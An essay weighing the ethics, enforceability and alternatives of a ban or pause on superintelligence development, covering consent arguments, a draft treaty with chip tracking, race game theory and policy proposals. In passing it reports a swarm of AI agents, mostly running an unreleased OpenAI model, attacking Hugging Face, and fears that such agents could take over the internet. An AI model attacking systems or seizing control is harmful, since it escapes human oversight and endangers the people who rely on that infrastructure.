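Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, asks the reader to imagine sitting in a taxi with two close relatives. A bridge ahead has begun to open, and the driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing all four people in the car. Häggström says any sane passenger would refuse. He compares the driver with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who was then about to release GPT-5. He argues that nobody could calculate the odds for GPT-5, that billions of lives were at stake, and that Altman, unlike the driver, had not asked the people he was putting at risk.

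Humanity's survival after OpenAI released GPT-5 doesn't prove that the decision was right, because the taxi would also have landed safely 99 times out of 100. But the taxi comparison makes the gamble look worse than it is, since few people would risk their lives to save five minutes and many might do so for extra centuries of life. The objection that people should be asked first still holds, however large the benefit.

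A doctor needs a patient's informed consent before operating. Applying that rule to AI would require the agreement of 8.3 billion people, and a single refusal would stop the project. Häggström considers this too strict, arguing that giving everyone a veto would amount to prohibiting any project that affects many people, and would have stopped the technological progress behind much of the world's wealth. But he cites the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who thinks that anything less than a veto shouldn't be called informed consent, because it doesn't let people opt out.

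Häggström therefore asks for collective consent, given through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters are well informed about it. In his 2026 criticism of Bostrom, he suggested that at least "a solid majority of the world's population" should consent. He also objected that Bostrom had written nothing about consent, and took this as a sign of a "shockingly elitist mindset".

Bostrom gave a reasonable answer when a reader raised a similar complaint. In his comparison with heart surgery, the patient presumably decides, and someone else can analyse the risks to inform that decision without claiming the right to make it. But developing superintelligence would be like one surgeon operating on 8.3 billion patients at once, many of them healthy.

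Häggström also complains that Bostrom mostly counts people's well-being and ignores much of what they want. He predicts most people would refuse even a 1% risk of dying in 2030 for the chance to live to 1,000. Decker believes people would accept some risk of death in exchange for immortality. Both could be right if "some risk" means less than 1%. Neither cites a survey, and the polls on superintelligence that campaigners quote did not include this choice.

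People who would die during a ban have not consented to it either. If every decision needed unanimous consent, a healthy student could veto the launch and a cancer patient could veto the ban. The rule couldn't decide between them unless one option counted as the default. Supporters of a ban can say that not building is the default, since the disease, not the government, would kill the patient. But a ban uses force, and a government that stopped a surgeon from operating would share the blame for the patient's death. The surgeon, however, has an operation to offer, while no company yet has a treatment for ageing, so a ban would take away only the chance of one.

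A majority vote would count the student and the patient equally, although either could be outvoted. No institution can hold a worldwide vote, and children, who have the most years at stake, would probably have no say. The US Congress represents about 4% of humanity, so a ban it passed would also fall short of Häggström's standard, but it would have more democratic support than a company's decision to launch. Voters could also reverse the ban, unlike an extinction, although doing so wouldn't bring back people who had died in the meantime.

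### A right not to face the risk

Someone who isn't a consequentialist may think that even a majority has no right to gamble with other people's lives. On this view, each person has a right not to be killed, and benefits to others do not override it. For example, it would be wrong for a surgeon to kill a healthy patient even if the patient's organs would save five other people.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom notes that the risk figure in his model can also stand for the share of the population that dies. In the model, an 18.6% chance of killing everyone is then no worse than a procedure that is certain to kill 1.5 billion people, chosen by lottery, and give everyone else much longer lives. Almost anyone would call that procedure mass murder. If Bostrom replied that running a risk is different from choosing victims, he would be accepting that it matters how people come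 to die, and adding up years of life could not settle the question.

Decker objects that people put others at risk all the time. A commuter may run over a pedestrian, and a conversation may spread the flu. If imposing any risk of death violated someone's rights, even leaving the house would be wrong. He concludes that anyone who argues about the size of the risk has accepted consequentialism.

Decker is right that a ban on all risk would be absurd, but his conclusion doesn't follow. A society can forbid people to expose others, without their consent, to more than a certain level of risk. Such a rule sets a numerical limit without weighing one person's benefit against another's death. Speed limits work this way, since a driver can't escape a fine by showing that the benefit of reaching a meeting on time outweighed the risk of injuring someone.

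Ordinary traffic also meets conditions that a superintelligence launch would not. Nearly everyone uses the roads, voters can change the traffic laws, and injured people can claim compensation. The risk is much smaller too. With nearly 40,000 road deaths a year, an American has roughly a 0.1% chance of dying that way in a decade. Evan Hubinger put the chance that AI will kill everyone within a decade above 10%.

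Defenders of a launch have a better reply than Decker's, which is that the organ donor gets nothing, whereas everyone exposed to the AI risk might also live longer. If the gamble improves each person's prospects, the launch doesn't sacrifice one person for another. But a doctor may not operate on an unwilling adult even if the operation would probably help her. The reply also fails for anyone whose prospects would get worse, such as a healthy 20-year-old who could safely wait for better odds.

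A rule that allows small risks still needs a limit. Even a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone amounts to about 8,000 expected deaths. Scott Aaronson calls the highest extinction risk someone would accept from AI development their "Faust parameter". He put his own at 2%, partly because AI might save humanity from other dangers. Häggström won't name a figure, but says his is far below the present risk.

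He also warns against applying the limit to each new model separately. If every release carried a 2% risk, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases. The limit would have to cover all companies together, so a government would need to divide the permitted risk among them.

### Who gains most from speed

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* argues that the old, the sick and the poor would gain most from an early launch. The poor and the sick have less to lose if the launch fails and more to gain if it succeeds, while the old and the sick may die before the odds improve. Prioritarians, who give extra weight to benefits for the worst off, should therefore favour an earlier launch than people who weigh everyone's benefits equally.

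One difficulty is that poor countries have younger populations, and young people can wait longer. Life expectancy at birth differs by more than 25 years between the richest and poorest countries, but this age difference makes the gap in average remaining years much smaller. According to Bostrom, some gap remains, so the poor still tend to have less time left.

It is also hard to say who is worst off, because the old have the fewest years left while the young have lived the fewest. Bostrom doesn't think having lived fewer years gives the young a stronger claim. He imagines a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old who will both die of a genetic condition at 30, and a single dose of a drug that would let one of them live to 50. Their claims to the drug seem about equal to him, although one has already lived twice as long. He finds it more plausible to compare the total length of people's lives. In rich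 countries, that might make people of around 80 the worst off, since younger people can expect to benefit from decades of medical progress.

Someone who thinks a life is complete at about 70 would give more weight to children's interests, because an early AI launch might stop children from reaching that age, whereas their grandparents already have. Bostrom rejects this view but accepts that it would justify a significantly longer wait. Grandparents may also want to wait for their grandchildren's sake, while grandchildren may want to hurry for their grandparents' sake, but he thinks these preferences roughly cancel out.

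Bostrom's argument about the poor depends on their receiving the treatments, but he sets aside most questions about who would benefit. Someone with a one in 100 chance of receiving treatment would face the same risk of extinction as a billionaire. For her, the highest acceptable risk in his now-or-never model falls from 97% to 25%.

### When households would veto AI

Even a launch that kills nobody could leave many people poorer. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) models an economy divided between a typical household and the owners of private AI companies. Andrew Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, wrote the paper's specification and preface, and AI agents produced most of the rest.

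In the model, the household starts with 70 of every 100 units of consumption. Each year there is a 1% chance of a sudden leap in AI that raises the total to 150, not counting ordinary growth. The leap has a 70% chance of favouring the household, which then receives all 150 units. Otherwise the household's share halves to 35%, leaving it with 52.5 units, a quarter less than before.

On average, the leap would raise the household's consumption to about 121 units. The development is also efficient in the economist's sense, because the winners gain enough to compensate the losers, though nothing obliges them to do so. A sufficiently cautious household would still rather stop AI development, even if that permanently reduced its consumption by 1%, because it would give up a probable large gain to avoid a smaller chance of losing a quarter of its living standard.

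Public stock markets offer only partial protection, because the household can buy shares in listed AI companies but not founders' stakes or shares in companies that don't exist yet. If it could trade claims on all of them, it could give up part of its gain in the good case for protection in the bad one. In the model, it would then receive 105 units either way and would never veto efficient development, provided the cost of a veto was as small as before.

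The result depends on strong assumptions. In the preface, Chen says that the main proposition about the veto is wrong as written and holds only if extinction risk is left out. Without that risk, the household in the numerical example still vetoes development, but its coefficient of relative risk aversion is 10. At 8, it would let development go ahead, and the highest value in Jones's table was 3. The example shows that a rational person could want to stop AI for fear of losing income, but not that most people should.

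Taxes could replace some of the missing ownership. By the model's formula, a 20% tax on the AI owners' consumption after a bad leap would return the household to its original 70 units, even if a tenth of the revenue were wasted. A much larger leap could multiply output by ten but halve the household's consumption. A 30% tax would then raise the household's consumption to three and a half times its original level, even if 27% of the revenue were wasted.

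If someone wants a ban only because AI might take her income, a share in the AI companies or a reliable promise of payments would be a better remedy. But the promise would have to bind a future government, which would need to tax people far richer than anyone is today. Neither remedy would help someone who mainly fears extinction.

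## Whether a ban could be enforced, and what enforcement would cost

A ban that stopped only the companies willing to obey it would do little to reduce the risk of extinction. If careful developers closed while careless ones carried on, the danger might grow, and everyone would still wait longer for new medicines. Supporters of a ban therefore have to explain how governments could enforce it and what enforcement would do to companies and researchers.

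The most detailed plan comes from MIRI, the institute behind *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty for a worldwide coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty would halt progress towards superintelligence until developers could build it safely, which might take decades. Scher and colleagues accept that neither government is ready to sign it.

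### The draft treaty

The treaty would forbid any training run above 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American bill. Developers would need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, and could use only methods on an approved list. Smaller runs would need no permission. Companies could keep running their existing models, but could not use more than 10²³ operations to train them further. The coalition could exempt safe uses such as driverless cars and medical systems.

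By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the upper limit. Scher and colleagues set this limit low because nobody can predict a model's abilities before training it.

Governments would enforce these limits by tracking AI chips. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, a widely used AI chip, would have to keep the chips in a registered facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Countries would have 120 days to find and register these clusters of chips. Inspectors would watch the facilities with cameras and power meters, and could rerun samples of operators' declared work. If inspectors could not tell what a chip was doing, the operator would have to switch it off.

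The treaty would also ban research that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, and work on better AI chips. Nobody could publish or teach the forbidden methods. Governments would interview researchers and keep track of where they worked. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, which is few enough to monitor. But about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and millions more know the basics.

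A country that broke the rules would normally face sanctions first. As a last resort, other countries could sabotage its computers, seize its chips or bomb its data centers, and the treaty's members would promise not to retaliate. A country could leave after 12 months' notice, but it would have to give up or disable its large chip clusters, and others could still attack it if it tried to build a superintelligence.

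The threat of force is believable against a small state. Scher and colleagues cite the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. The threat is much less believable against the United States or China, which have nuclear weapons and are the countries most able to build a superintelligence. Each would have to comply with the treaty mainly because it wanted the other to comply.

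### Finding the chips

Large data centers are hard to hide. One with a few hundred thousand chips uses as much power as a small city, and satellites can detect its transmission lines and waste heat. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find sites with as few as 10,000 H100s. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and expect those with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. Under their timetable, countries would register the smallest clusters only in the second year, long after the treaty's 120-day deadline.

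Someone with hidden chips could break the limit quickly. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100 chips into China. A secret facility with 1,000 of them could pass 10²⁴ operations in 12 days.

A country that suspected such a facility could request an inspection at 24 hours' notice. But the treaty's executive council would have to approve it unanimously, and the council would begin with only two members, the United States and China, so each could veto an inspection of its own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention, on which the draft bases these inspections, has a better rule that lets an inspection go ahead unless three quarters of the council vote to stop it. Under that rule, neither country could block an inspection alone.

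Enforcement would become much harder once someone had trained a dangerous model. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, notes that training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few. The weights of the best open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. No country can prove to a rival that it has deleted every copy. Barnett therefore wants governments to start tracking chips now, even if they have not decided on a ban.

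This is a problem for Bostrom's advice to pause just before release, because by then the dangerous system would exist and a treaty would have to cover every small cluster able to run it. Barnett also counts a model as dangerous if it substantially speeds up the development of a more dangerous successor. If AI is already accelerating research at Anthropic as much as METR estimates, the easiest time to impose a ban may have passed.

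### How better algorithms wear out a fixed limit

Developers keep finding better training methods and data, so they need less compute each year to reach the same level of ability. Anson Ho guessed in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026) that the compute needed falls tenfold a year. He gave an 80% chance that the true rate lies between twofold and fiftyfold. The MIRI draft uses an older estimate of threefold.

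Suppose that when the treaty begins, the best model anyone may legally train takes 10²⁴ operations. Someone with 16 unregistered H100s would need two years to train it. The table shows how long the same chips would take to train an equally capable model later, if research went on as before.

| Years after the treaty begins | Compute needed falls twofold a year | Threefold | Tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
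| 0 | 2 years | 2 years | 2 years |
| 1 | 1 year | 8 months | 10 weeks |
| 2 | 6 months | 12 weeks | 7 days |
| 3 | 3 months | 27 days | 18 hours |
| 4 | 46 days | 9 days | 2 hours |
| 5 | 23 days | 3 days | 11 minutes |

At Ho's rate, a legal run of 10²⁴ operations in the fifth year would achieve as much as a run of 10²⁹ operations at the start. To keep the original ceiling on ability, the coalition would have to cut the limit to 10¹⁹ operations, which a single H100 can perform in under three hours.

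The exact times are not very reliable. With fiftyfold progress, the last entry would be a fraction of a second, which is hard to believe. Estimates of the yearly rate range from about threefold, in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), to about sixtyfold, in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. The lower figure is based on the falling price of running models, not on the compute used to train them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compared individual models directly and found a median of about tenfold and a range from 2 to 400, but called the method quite unreliable.

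A limit on compute might also slow progress in algorithms. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), two changes could account for most of that progress between 2017 and 2023. Developers adopted the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and found a better balance between model size and training data. Both changes save more compute in larger models, so some of the measured progress may have come from building bigger models. But the evidence is thin, because the researchers ran experiments of at most 10¹⁸ operations and extrapolated to 10²³.

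Ho suspects that much of the remaining progress comes from better data, which a compute limit would not prevent. Developers could have today's strongest models generate training material for small ones. DistilBERT, an early example of a model that learned from a larger one, kept 97% of the larger model's abilities and needed 3% of its training compute.

This explains why Scher and colleagues want to restrict research, although they admit it is normally a bad idea to do so. If the restrictions slowed progress from tenfold to twofold a year, the hidden chips would need 23 days in the fifth year instead of 11 minutes. The coalition would still have to lower its limits regularly.

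### The race as a game

Many critics think a ban would fail because each country would gain by cheating, even if all would be better off if all obeyed. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) examines this argument using game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide.

In one model, two states each choose whether to race or pause. A state that races moves faster, but if it wins, it has a 15% chance of losing control of its superintelligence. A state that pauses takes no such risk and may still win. Winning and keeping control is worth 1, and losing to a state that keeps control is worth 0 if the winner takes everything. If either state loses control, both lose *C*.

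The next table applies their formula to two equally capable states, with *C* set at 1. Each cell gives the payoff to the United States first and to China second.

| | China pauses | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US pauses** | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.06, 0.57 |
| **US races** | 0.57, 0.06 | 0.28, 0.28 |

Whatever China does, the United States gets more by racing, and the same is true for China. Both therefore race and get 0.28 each, although each would get 0.50 if both paused, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma.

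Raising *C* to 5 changes the choice.

| | China pauses | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US pauses** | 0.50, 0.50 | −0.43, 0.08 |
| **US races** | 0.08, −0.43 | −0.33, −0.33 |

If China pauses, the United States now does better by pausing too. It should race only if it expects China to race, so the two countries need a way to trust each other.

In general, a state gains nothing by breaking a mutual pause if

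*C* ≥ (*W*/*r*)(1 − e^(−*B*))*q* − 1.

*W* is the winner's advantage, which is 1 when the winner takes everything. *r* is the risk from racing, and *q* is the chance that the rival wins if both states make the same choice. *B* measures how much speed a state gains by racing, and is 1.5 in these examples. For two equal states the limit is about 1.6, so compared with a safe loss, losing control must be at least 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. If *C* is above 8.9, a state should pause even when its rival races.

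Most people would probably say extinction is far more than 1.6 times as bad as losing a race. But the answer also depends on how likely a government thinks extinction is. If racing gave the same speed but carried only a 1% risk, the limit would rise from 1.6 to about 38.

An unequal race is less stable. If one state has a 90% chance of winning when both make the same choice, then with *C* between about 1 and 3.7, that state should pause whatever its rival does. The weaker state should then race to take advantage of the pause. This is a reason for the United States not to stop alone.

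Verification can make a pause worthwhile even in the first table. If China noticed American cheating in time and began to race as well, the United States would get 0.28 instead of 0.57. About a one in four chance of that response would be enough to make cheating worse for the United States than pausing. Inspectors could therefore deter cheating without catching every violation, though a country that feared extinction might still find a one in four chance of detection far too low.

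The model fits a temporary pause better than a permanent ban. In the model, states that pause can still develop a superintelligence safely, and the 0.50 in each table is their chance of winning that way. Under a permanent ban nobody would win, so each government would have to value its safety from the other enough to give up its own chance of winning.

Roussel and colleagues also argue that governments increasingly fear losing control, which would make a pause more attractive. They cite the 2023 open letter, which had more than 30,000 signatures, and a poll that year in which 61% of Americans thought AI posed risks to humanity. They add that 28 countries signed a declaration at Bletchley Park in Britain that year raising concerns about catastrophic AI risks, and that several governments then set up AI safety institutes.

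This evidence is suggestive but rather weak, because most of it comes from 2023 and 2024 and signing a declaration commits a government to little. The researchers also cite President Biden's order on AI safety, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. Two of them work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition. Later events give their argument more support. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI all called for slower frontier development, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026).

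### China's position

China's first response to those calls was hostile. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that fear-mongering and "vicious competition" would hamper good governance. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had just argued that a Chinese lead in AI would threaten American security.

Guo was more conciliatory the next day. In Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026), he called for prompt safeguards to keep AI from "getting out of control" and said China gave equal weight to development and security. He did not endorse a ban, but wanted the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI and said no country or company could find effective solutions alone.

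A council run by Washington and Beijing would fit poorly with that position. China has also been building its own organisation, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which 29 countries agreed in July 2026 to found in Shanghai (Sajid, 2026, *China says nations free to choose AI models*). But Beijing might accept the council, because a veto over the treaty would give it more power than it could expect in most UN bodies. In mid-November the two governments were still discussing a possible summit, according to EconoTimes' *China Rejects Political Divisions in AI, Says U.S. Summit Talks Continue*.

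The United States has far more computing power than China. *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, a 2025 study by Konstantin Pilz and colleagues, found that the United States had about 75% of the capacity it identified and China had 15%, although it covered only a fraction of the world's machines. The United States would therefore give up more than China under a treaty that held both countries to 10²⁴ operations, and China could gain from the treaty even if its leaders doubted that AI would kill anyone.

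America leads in compute, but Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that a Chinese company would catch up in about six months if the United States paused alone.

### What earlier bans achieved

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. They feared the experiments could create new diseases. Scientists appear to have complied until February 1975, when a conference at Asilomar in California replaced the pause with safety rules. The rules still barred the most dangerous experiments, such as cloning DNA that contained toxin genes. The feared diseases never appeared, the American government relaxed its rules within a few years, and by 1982 doctors could prescribe insulin made by engineered bacteria.

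The 1974 pause on some recombinant DNA experiments shows that researchers can stop and start again. But it lasted only seven months and covered a few kinds of experiment, in a field that relied heavily on public grants. Nicholas Wade reported in *Science* in 1977 that a University of California team, racing to clone the commercially valuable insulin gene, had broken the safety rules that replaced the pause. AI companies have much more money at stake, and their investors expect a return.

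The Biological Weapons Convention shows that countries can secretly violate a treaty that has no inspections. It opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. The Soviet Union signed it, then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme to tens of thousands of employees. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and Russia did not admit the real cause until 1992.

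A frontier data center is easier to spot than a bioweapons laboratory, which can look like a vaccine factory. But research on algorithms is at least as easy to hide as research on germs, because a small team needs only ordinary offices and a modest number of chips. Governments would also have more reason to cheat on an AI ban than on a bioweapons ban, because AI, unlike anthrax, is expected to be profitable.

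Italy tried to restrict the use of AI, not its development. On 31 March 2023 its data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and the company blocked ChatGPT there for about four weeks. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries, and found that Italian programmers' output fell by about half in the first two working days, then recovered. Use of tools for bypassing internet blocks rose at the same time.

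The effect on output is less certain than the evasion. In a later study of more than 36,000 users, the same economists found that less experienced Italian programmers briefly produced more and better code without ChatGPT, while experienced ones did worse on routine tasks. The evasion is little evidence of how a ban on training would work, because a programmer can reach a foreign website in minutes, but a company can't move 100,000 chips as easily. The company could, however, rent or build a data center in a country without a ban.

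### How a pause could backfire

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* lists fourteen ways that a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. A campaign might radicalise a few supporters or discredit people who warned of a disaster that never came, though Bostrom says it could also do good, for example by attracting money for safety research. He worries more about what would happen if governments imposed a pause.

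#### Work could move to worse hands

Under a ban, AI development might continue in secret or move to less cooperative countries. If the law exempted national security, development might also move from companies to armies, with less public oversight and more interest in weapons.

Supporters of a ban accept that a purely national one is vulnerable to this, so they propose a treaty that covers every country and its armed forces. But the MIRI draft would allow lighter physical inspection of sensitive military sites, where a government would be most likely to hide forbidden work. Neither army would be likely to accept the treaty without that concession.

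#### Enforcement could make governments too powerful

Bostrom fears that the powers needed to enforce a pause could push the world towards totalitarian rule. Scher and colleagues reply that a superintelligence would concentrate power much more, perhaps in the hands of one to ten people. They note that governments already inspect nuclear plants and restrict nuclear research. To prevent abuse, they suggest keeping enforcement powers narrow and under joint international control.

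This is a good defence of registering chips, since few private individuals own a $500,000 cluster, but a weaker one of policing research. A ban on teaching or publishing certain algorithms would restrict speech, and American courts have never even settled whether the secrecy rules for nuclear weapons are constitutional. If better algorithms made home computers dangerous, governments would have to monitor them too, which Scher and colleagues themselves consider morally undesirable.

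#### Progress could jump when the pause ended

During a pause on training, factories could keep making chips and researchers could keep improving algorithms. When the pause ended, developers could use the new chips and algorithms all at once. If algorithms became ten times more efficient each year for three years, the same chips could do 1,000 times as much, and there would be many more of them. AI might then advance faster than safety researchers could keep up with.

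The draft treaty tries to prevent this build-up by restricting research and letting the council cap chip production. It also suggests that development might resume only in a single project under international supervision. These measures would probably help, but a simple pause on large training runs would include none of them. A cap on chips would also raise the cost of running existing AI for hospitals and other users.

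#### A temporary pause could become permanent

Bostrom thinks a strict worldwide ban is the kind of pause most likely to become permanent, because it would leave no country where development could continue.

Scher and colleagues answer that the treaty would be reviewed every three years and could end once researchers had a long record of solving alignment problems. But the council could change the treaty only by consensus, so either the United States or China could keep it in force indefinitely. Scher and colleagues count this as a strength because it protects the limits from short-term pressure, but someone who wants the pause to end when the science is ready should see it as a flaw.

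Bostrom suggests a smaller deal in which both countries suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors check that their biggest data centers are idle. This would be much easier to enforce. Even after a year of tenfold progress, 16 hidden chips would need ten weeks to train a model at the treaty's original limit, so a one-year suspension could probably be enforced without a research ban or a search for small clusters. Scher and colleagues think even five years might not be enough to solve alignment, and a pause that long would need both measures.

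## How a ban compares with lesser measures

Even a ban that governments could enforce might be the wrong choice if a milder law removed most of the danger. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 10% with no new rules, 4% with compulsory safety tests and 2% with a ban. The ban lowers the risk by eight percentage points compared with doing nothing, but by only two compared with the tests. It is better than the tests only if that two-point reduction outweighs the extra harm the ban does.

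### Amodei's plan to slow down

The alternative to a ban that drew the most attention came from Amodei (2026), who heads a company that a ban would hit. On 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he called for companies to slow the growth of AI's abilities so that safety work could keep up. He wrote that AI progress had sped up drastically since the summer because AI was helping to build its successors. He also feared that within 6–12 months a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet.

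His plan has three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators, such as METR, the kind of access employees have, so they could check its training process as well as its finished models. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones, to the extent that compliance could be verified. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step.

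Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because studying that year's models to learn about dangerous AI was like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Today's models are capable enough to be worth studying, and he believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, though he doesn't say by how much.

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026) sets out five principles for a law. The law would require risk assessments, independent testing and embedded evaluators, limit how fast AI improves itself, and pace the frontier as a whole. According to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*, the last principle would let regulators block the training or use of models above certain levels of ability if their safeguards had not kept up. Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both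 infeasible and undesirable".

The speed limit might be a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a powerful new model to develop its successor. A 90-day wait would still allow four generations of AI a year, and a 60-day wait six, with each generation helping to build the next. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI called this pace "too fast". But the rule would have its greatest effect in the case people fear most, where AI builds better successors very quickly. If AI could otherwise build one every week, a 90-day wait would make the process about 13 times slower.

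Anthropic's own pause is short. It has delayed the main training of its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and now waits 14 days before using a new model for research on its successor.

### How rivals and Trump responded

Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed with Amodei the same day and promised to admit evaluators too. He added that pacing did not mean stopping. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns the AI developer xAI, wrote "Dario is right", according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*. In July, 1,171 employees of frontier companies had already signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a deliberate slowdown.

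Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, called the risks overblown. President Trump phoned him on stage at a conference on 14 September and said that robots would not take over the world and that the whole idea was "a hoax", according to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. Huang sells chips to the companies that would slow down, so his interest is at least as obvious as Amodei's.

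Trump's better argument is that America leads China and should stay ahead. A slowdown would use up part of that lead, which Scher and colleagues estimate at about six months if the United States stopped alone. Amodei wants to protect the lead with tighter controls on chip exports. Those controls would gain time, but they might also make China less willing to negotiate.

Two weeks after calling the danger a hoax, Trump announced a voluntary accord on "super intelligence". Amodei, Musk, Huang, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Sundar Pichai of Google and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed it. They promised internal controls on their models, a team to check those controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee the whole process. Nobody can enforce the accord in court, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. CNA's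 *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies have since agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027.

### Approval before release

Earlier in 2026, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed a system for frontier models similar to the one for new planes, which need the Federal Aviation Administration's approval before they can be sold. An outside tester would examine each large model for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block or reverse the model's release.

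Approval before release would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide by the law firm Holland & Knight, reports that about 95% of the agents involved were running an internal research model that OpenAI had not released. Amodei's November principles would partly close this gap by requiring companies to assess the risks before training a powerful model or using it internally.

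An approval system is stricter when the maker has to prove a product safe than when the regulator has to prove it dangerous. Under Amodei's earlier proposal, the government could block a model that testers found to pose an unacceptable risk, so a model with unclear results would probably go on sale. Drug regulators instead keep a medicine off the market until its maker shows that it is safe and effective. If AI regulators did the same, they might have to refuse every model much stronger than today's, since nobody yet has a test that could show such a model to be safe. The approval requirement would then amount to a ban on those models until the tests became good enough.

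Amodei accepts that his comparison with aircraft may not hold for long. He says the most powerful systems may come to resemble nuclear material that could be made into weapons, and that governments might then need more aggressive rules.

Several bipartisan bills in Congress would require audits or evaluations before release, but none has become law, according to Tam's *United States*. California already makes large developers publish their safety plans and report critical incidents, and a New York law takes effect in January 2027. Democrats will hold at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats in the new Congress, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member votes. Trump could therefore block a mild law as easily as a ban unless many Republicans voted to override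 him, though they are more likely to do that for a mild law.

A regulator would also need expert staff. The American government's AI testing centre gets about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to AP's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

### Using the laws that already exist

Trump says no new rules are needed because the government already has "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over AI companies. David Sacks, who advises him on technology, says a company whose product enabled a damaging cyberattack would face enormous claims for compensation. WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026) quotes both men.

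Existing law has a clear advantage over every bill because it doesn't require anyone to define superintelligence. A court only has to decide who caused the harm and whether they were at fault. Existing law also leaves harmless uses of AI alone. For fraud and ordinary hacking, better enforcement may be all a country needs.

The threat of a lawsuit deters companies much less when the potential harm is a catastrophe. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion takes a 1% risk of causing $100 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $1 trillion, but the company can't pay more than it owns, so its expected loss is only $10 billion. If everyone died, it would pay nothing. Criminal law is also weak here, because hacking offences generally require intent, and OpenAI never told its agents to attack Hugging Face.

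Amodei wants to keep liability and add regulation, so that a company that followed the safety rules could still be sued for carelessness. thezvi agrees with him about this in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, but criticises much else in the plan.

### The British government's compact

The British government rejected Sobel's bill, but it has taken up one request from the bill's supporters. Stan reports that the MPs and peers who wrote to Andy Burnham in September also asked him to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, the group of the world's largest economies, to seek an international agreement. On 30 November he said he would use the presidency to negotiate a "Manchester Compact".

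10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists four guardrails for the compact. People must be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers must be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts must be able to check developers' work. AI must serve good ends and stay out of the hands of bad actors. Burnham also wants countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI systems.

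Taken literally, that principle would forbid a superintelligence that nobody could control. But so far the compact has no penalty and no limit on compute or ability, and Trump has dismissed the need for international guardrails. The compact may also come too late. Burnham hopes leaders will sign it in November 2027, but Amodei fears a swarm could take over the internet during a period that ends at least two months earlier. Burnham has acknowledged that the world can't wait until the signing to act.

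| Measure | Harm from a released model | Break-in during a company's own test | Training a much stronger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing law | Punishes it afterwards | Punishes it if a court finds fault | Allows it |
| White House accord | Voluntary checks | Voluntary checks | Allows it |
| Approval before release | Can block or withdraw the model | Does not cover it | Allows it |
| Amodei's five principles | Can block the model | Evaluators may prevent it | Slows it, and can block it |
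| Manchester Compact | Not yet settled | Not yet settled | Not yet settled |
| Sanders–Casar bill | Can take the model offline | Continues with existing models | Pauses it, then requires permission, and forbids superintelligence for good |

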